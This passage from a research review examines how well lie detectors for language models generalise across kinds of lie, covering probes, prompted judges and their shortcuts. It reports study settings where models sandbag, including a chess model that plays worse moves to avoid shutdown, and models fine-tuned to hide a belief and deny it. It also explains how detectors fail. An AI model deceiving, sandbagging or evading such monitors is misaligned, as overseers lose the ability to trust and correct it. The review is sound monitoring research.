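The last step changed about a quarter of the labels. The settings included factual lies, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy), denials of ability, and false explanations of how the model had reached an answer. In one setting, a chess-playing model learns that it will be shut down if its rating rises too high, and then picks the worse of two moves.

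Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether they had lied, then tested them on both halves. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so this detector is more flexible than a probe. On the lie types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. The difference of 0.20–0.25 is a held-out gap only if the two halves are equally hard to judge.

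Detectors trained on one kind of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other kinds. A detector trained on a model denying that it could do a task with ASCII text also worked on the chess setting, where the model again pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

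### Asking a larger model

When Hopkins and colleagues simply asked Gemma-3-27B about lies, without fine-tuning it, its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98–0.99. Models generally did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

A prompted model is a useful baseline because it does not train on the 12 settings and so cannot learn shortcuts from them. Fine-tuning a small model on known lies looks like a poor alternative, but the comparison is uneven. The larger model was judging its own lies, not Gemma's, and in some settings the system prompt openly told the model to lie, so any careful reader of the whole transcript could tell. The labels also came from another large model, GPT-5, which read the transcripts. It agreed with a human annotator on 60–100% of examples,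 depending on the category, and the annotator checked no more than ten in each. If a model hid a goal without leaving any clue in the text, a reader of transcripts would have much less evidence.

### When the ranking is reversed

In 2026 an independent researcher tried a similar probe on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging responses that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released. The researcher trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two, for six tests per model and 30 in all. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset. The average on the other datasets was 0.468.

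The average near 0.5 includes some strong results in the wrong direction. In five tests, probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging. At 0.157, an honest response gets a higher deception score than a deceptive one in 84% of pairs. The score is therefore informative about the label, as the corner mark was at the hospital that put it on healthy patients. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.84, but a user would need labelled examples from the new setting to know to reverse it. The other 25 tests average about 0.52, so most of the remaining transfer was also poor.

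The sandbagging dataset contains a shortcut. Most of the honest answers are to general exam questions and most of the deceptive ones are to questions about dangerous knowledge, so a rule that uses only the source of the question has an AUROC of 0.946. This may explain why even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 within that dataset, but not why probes trained on role-play rank the answers in reverse. The small models were also processing responses written by a 70-billion-parameter model, and may not have represented another model's wrong answers as deceptive.

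The researcher suspected the answer format, because the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses are structured answers to multiple-choice questions. A follow-up replaced every sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that gave the chosen answer. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on role-play for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
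|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same format change raised one score and lowered the other. Format clearly affects the result, but the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so the experiment can't show that format alone caused the reversal.

Other choices in building the probe may matter as much. Yoo and Skapars (2026) also trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the five-model study. They used a later layer and scaled the activations differently. The two datasets alone therefore don't determine whether the ranking is reversed.

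Some reversals are more persistent. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on cases where a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. Six kinds of probe on two layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B mostly had AUROCs of 0.12–0.19. They note that the benchmark paper had reported 0.12 for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. One possible reason is that a false denial resembles a polite refusal, which in other data usually appears in honest responses, but they did not test this.

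### Training on one type, half the types or all but one

As with hospitals, each score estimates how well a detector trained on r lie types would perform on a new type. With 12 types, r is 1 if researchers train on one type at a time, 6 if they train on half, and 11 if they leave one out. A detector for actual use would train on all 12, so leaving one out comes closest to the training data it would have.

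Training on a single type of lie is the most demanding design. If all the lies in the training data are denials of ability, a detector that only recognizes denials makes no mistakes on that data. A bad score on other types is therefore weak evidence about how a detector trained on many types would do, though a good score, such as that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is more impressive. The design is also useful for finding which types resemble each other.

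With more types in training, a left-out type is more likely to have a similar type among them. Suppose that the ASCII setting is the only one of the other 11 that helps a detector with chess sandbagging. If the detector trains on one of those 11 at random, the chance that it trains on the ASCII setting is 1 in 11. If it trains on a random half of all the types that doesn't include chess, the chance is 6 in 11. If only chess is left out, the ASCII setting is always in the training data. The score on chess would therefore rise across these designs even if no detector learned anything about lying in general. Leaving out all denials of ability together would prevent this.

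It is not clear how much adding types of lie helps, beyond supplying relatives of the type being tested. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining lie types did not improve transfer. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of the three, and the mixture was not the best choice for any of their four test sets. However, every training set had 1,000 examples, so the mixture had fewer of each type. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which probes for true and false statements lost about 25% accuracy on new tasks when trained on one dataset, but worked well on them when trained on more than 40. Training on more sources also appeared to help the probes for malicious prompts.

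Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their domains together, and it did well on every one. This shows that a single probe can handle all the domains. But the training data included other examples from the test domain, so this is not an all-but-one result, and it doesn't show that researchers could find such a probe without examples of the lie they want to detect.

### Lies instilled by training

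Cooney and colleagues studied a more relevant kind of lie by fine-tuning models to hide something. One model had learned that the user was a woman. It used feminine word endings when translating a sentence about the user's day into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers made 13 such models from two versions of Qwen and discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. This check matters because a model trained to say false things may come to believe them, or may repeat them without any belief, and it would not be lying in either case.

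The table compares lies that a prompt had elicited with lies instilled by fine-tuning. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

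The first probe still ranked the answers fairly well but was almost useless at the threshold Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This detector had an advantage because the remaining responses were those whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

To find the cause of the drops, Cooney and colleagues induced the gender lies with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted lies, so fine-tuning probably caused its earlier failure. The other two detectors in the table also did poorly on the prompted lies, which suggests that their drops were caused by the kind of lie rather than by how the model acquired it.

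### Truth and obedience

The simplest explanation for poor transfer is that detectors learn features that accompany lies in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such features in eight published probes. They had three language models adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They counted a persona's claim as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable, since Hopkins and colleagues suggest that playing a role may change what a model believes.

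In the basic test, false answers followed a persona prompt and true answers followed a neutral one, so the prompt alone revealed the label. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. A further test separated truth from instruction-following. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong one followed the formatting instruction.

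The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
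| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Some of its training examples include an instruction to give the wrong answer, so a true answer disobeys the instruction. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data for that purpose. Its score of 0.976 on personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Breaking the link between truth and obedience in the training data helped with a different kind of falsehood, as one would expect if obedience had been a shortcut.

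But the closest earlier probe already scored 0.885 there, so the new examples can account for only a modest part of the new probe's success. The test questions also cover only facts that the ordinary assistant gets right, so a probe could do well by detecting false statements rather than lies, and such a probe could miss a model that misdescribes its own goals. Obedience is probably not the only shortcut. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC with a shared persona prompt was 0.171.

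### One kind of deception or several

A detector could also fail on a new type of lie because models represent that type differently, in which case there may be no single core feature of lying to learn. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with the same simple facts but different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, including pairs for 16 types of deception such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

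A general instruction to be honest or deceptive gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen with a few examples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the specialised probes separately for each dataset gave 0.797. This last figure overstates the performance to expect on new data, because the researchers used the test results to pick the probes. Part of the advantage is real, though. When they split each dataset in two, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

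In another test, Natarajan and colleagues generated new examples of each of the 16 types and checked whether the probe for that type did best. The matching probe beat the general probe for 12 types but was among the top three for only eight. Many of the probes did well on several of the types, and the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types were strongly correlated. Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes partly detect a shared intent to deceive.

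A probe that fits a dataset well may also fit its shortcuts. On one dataset, the general probe had an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe trained on lying under pressure had 0.697. Many of the lies in that dataset come from a model acting as a company spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This would be another case of the obedience shortcut, and the better probe might score higher simply because it relies on that shortcut less.

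Ying and colleagues propose that models have some directions in their activations that separate true from false statements in many domains, and others that do so in only a few. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement, from definitions to ethics, also worked on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on a dataset in which the user expects falsehoods. After removing the shared directions from the activations, the researchers still found directions that worked for one domain and were near chance on the others.

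Their joint probe could have succeeded even if the model has no single concept, because each activation has 8,192 numbers, enough for a linear probe to add up a separate detector for each domain. Steering the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave some reason to suspect this. Pushing its activations along most of the domain-specific directions made right answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction had the opposite effect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* likewise reports that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it.

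Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from the similarity of two probes. If the probes have weights w_A and w_B, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, the similarity is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If w_B comes from a probe trained on the test domain, the result mostly confirms that a probe works there when its scores correlate with those of a probe that already does. Researchers can use it to describe how two known types of lie are related, but not to predict performance on an unknown type, because nobody can train the second probe for that type.

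### Useful and misleading directions

A probe may also have learned something general about deception and combined it with features that mislead it elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars looked for such a mixture in their role-play probe. They expressed the activations in terms of 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most. Then they searched for a small set of components that would make a probe trained on role-play work on another dataset:

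1. Start with no components.
2. For each remaining component, add it to the set, retrain the probe on role-play, and score it on labelled examples from the other dataset.
3. Keep the component that helps most.
4. Repeat until no component raises the AUROC by more than 0.001.

With 8 to 15 components, the probe did nearly as well as one trained on the other dataset. Its AUROC was 0.83 instead of 0.606 on sandbagging, and 0.93 instead of 0.706 on one of two insider-trading datasets. The final scores come from examples that the search had not used, so the search did not just fit individual examples.

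But the search used labels from the test dataset, so it could have chosen components that match a shortcut there. In the sandbagging data, a component that separates dangerous topics from general ones would look very useful. Yoo and Skapars therefore also selected components without any test data. They gave a language model the role-play examples that activated each component most and least, and had it rate how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. The 19 components with the highest ratings gave an AUROC of 0.881 on the insider-trading dataset, which closes 78% of the gap to the search, and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closes 25%. The insider-trading result is good evidence that the original probe contained something useful, at least for this one model and training set.

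### How to separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results if researchers vary lie type and format independently. These would then be crossed groupings, like people and video clips in the emotion studies. Suppose researchers train a detector on sycophantic lies in free dialogue.

| Test data | If it learned the format | If kinds of lie differ inside the model |
|---|---|---|
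| Sycophantic lies in multiple-choice answers | Score falls | Score holds |
| Denials of ability in free dialogue | Score holds | Score falls |

The first column assumes that the format feature keeps its relation to the label in the new dialogues. If both scores fall, both explanations may be partly right. Most existing datasets cannot be used for this test because each type of lie comes in its own format. Hopkins and colleagues found strong transfer between similar-looking settings, which favours the format explanation, but those settings often shared a type of lie as well.

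Researchers can also test a suspected shortcut by changing the training data to break its link with lies. If scores then rise on types of lie that still aren't in training, the shortcut was at least part of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues have done this for obedience, and their work is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, though only for false statements of fact. If the score on a left-out type stays low after many such corrections, while a detector trained on that type works in new formats, that type is more likely to be a separate kind of deception.

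To check for useful directions mixed with misleading ones, researchers could choose the components using labels from several types of lie, then test the probe on a type left out of that choice. A large improvement on the left-out type would mean that the useful directions are shared across types. If the probe improved only on the types used to choose the components, the search would have found several separate detectors or shortcuts.
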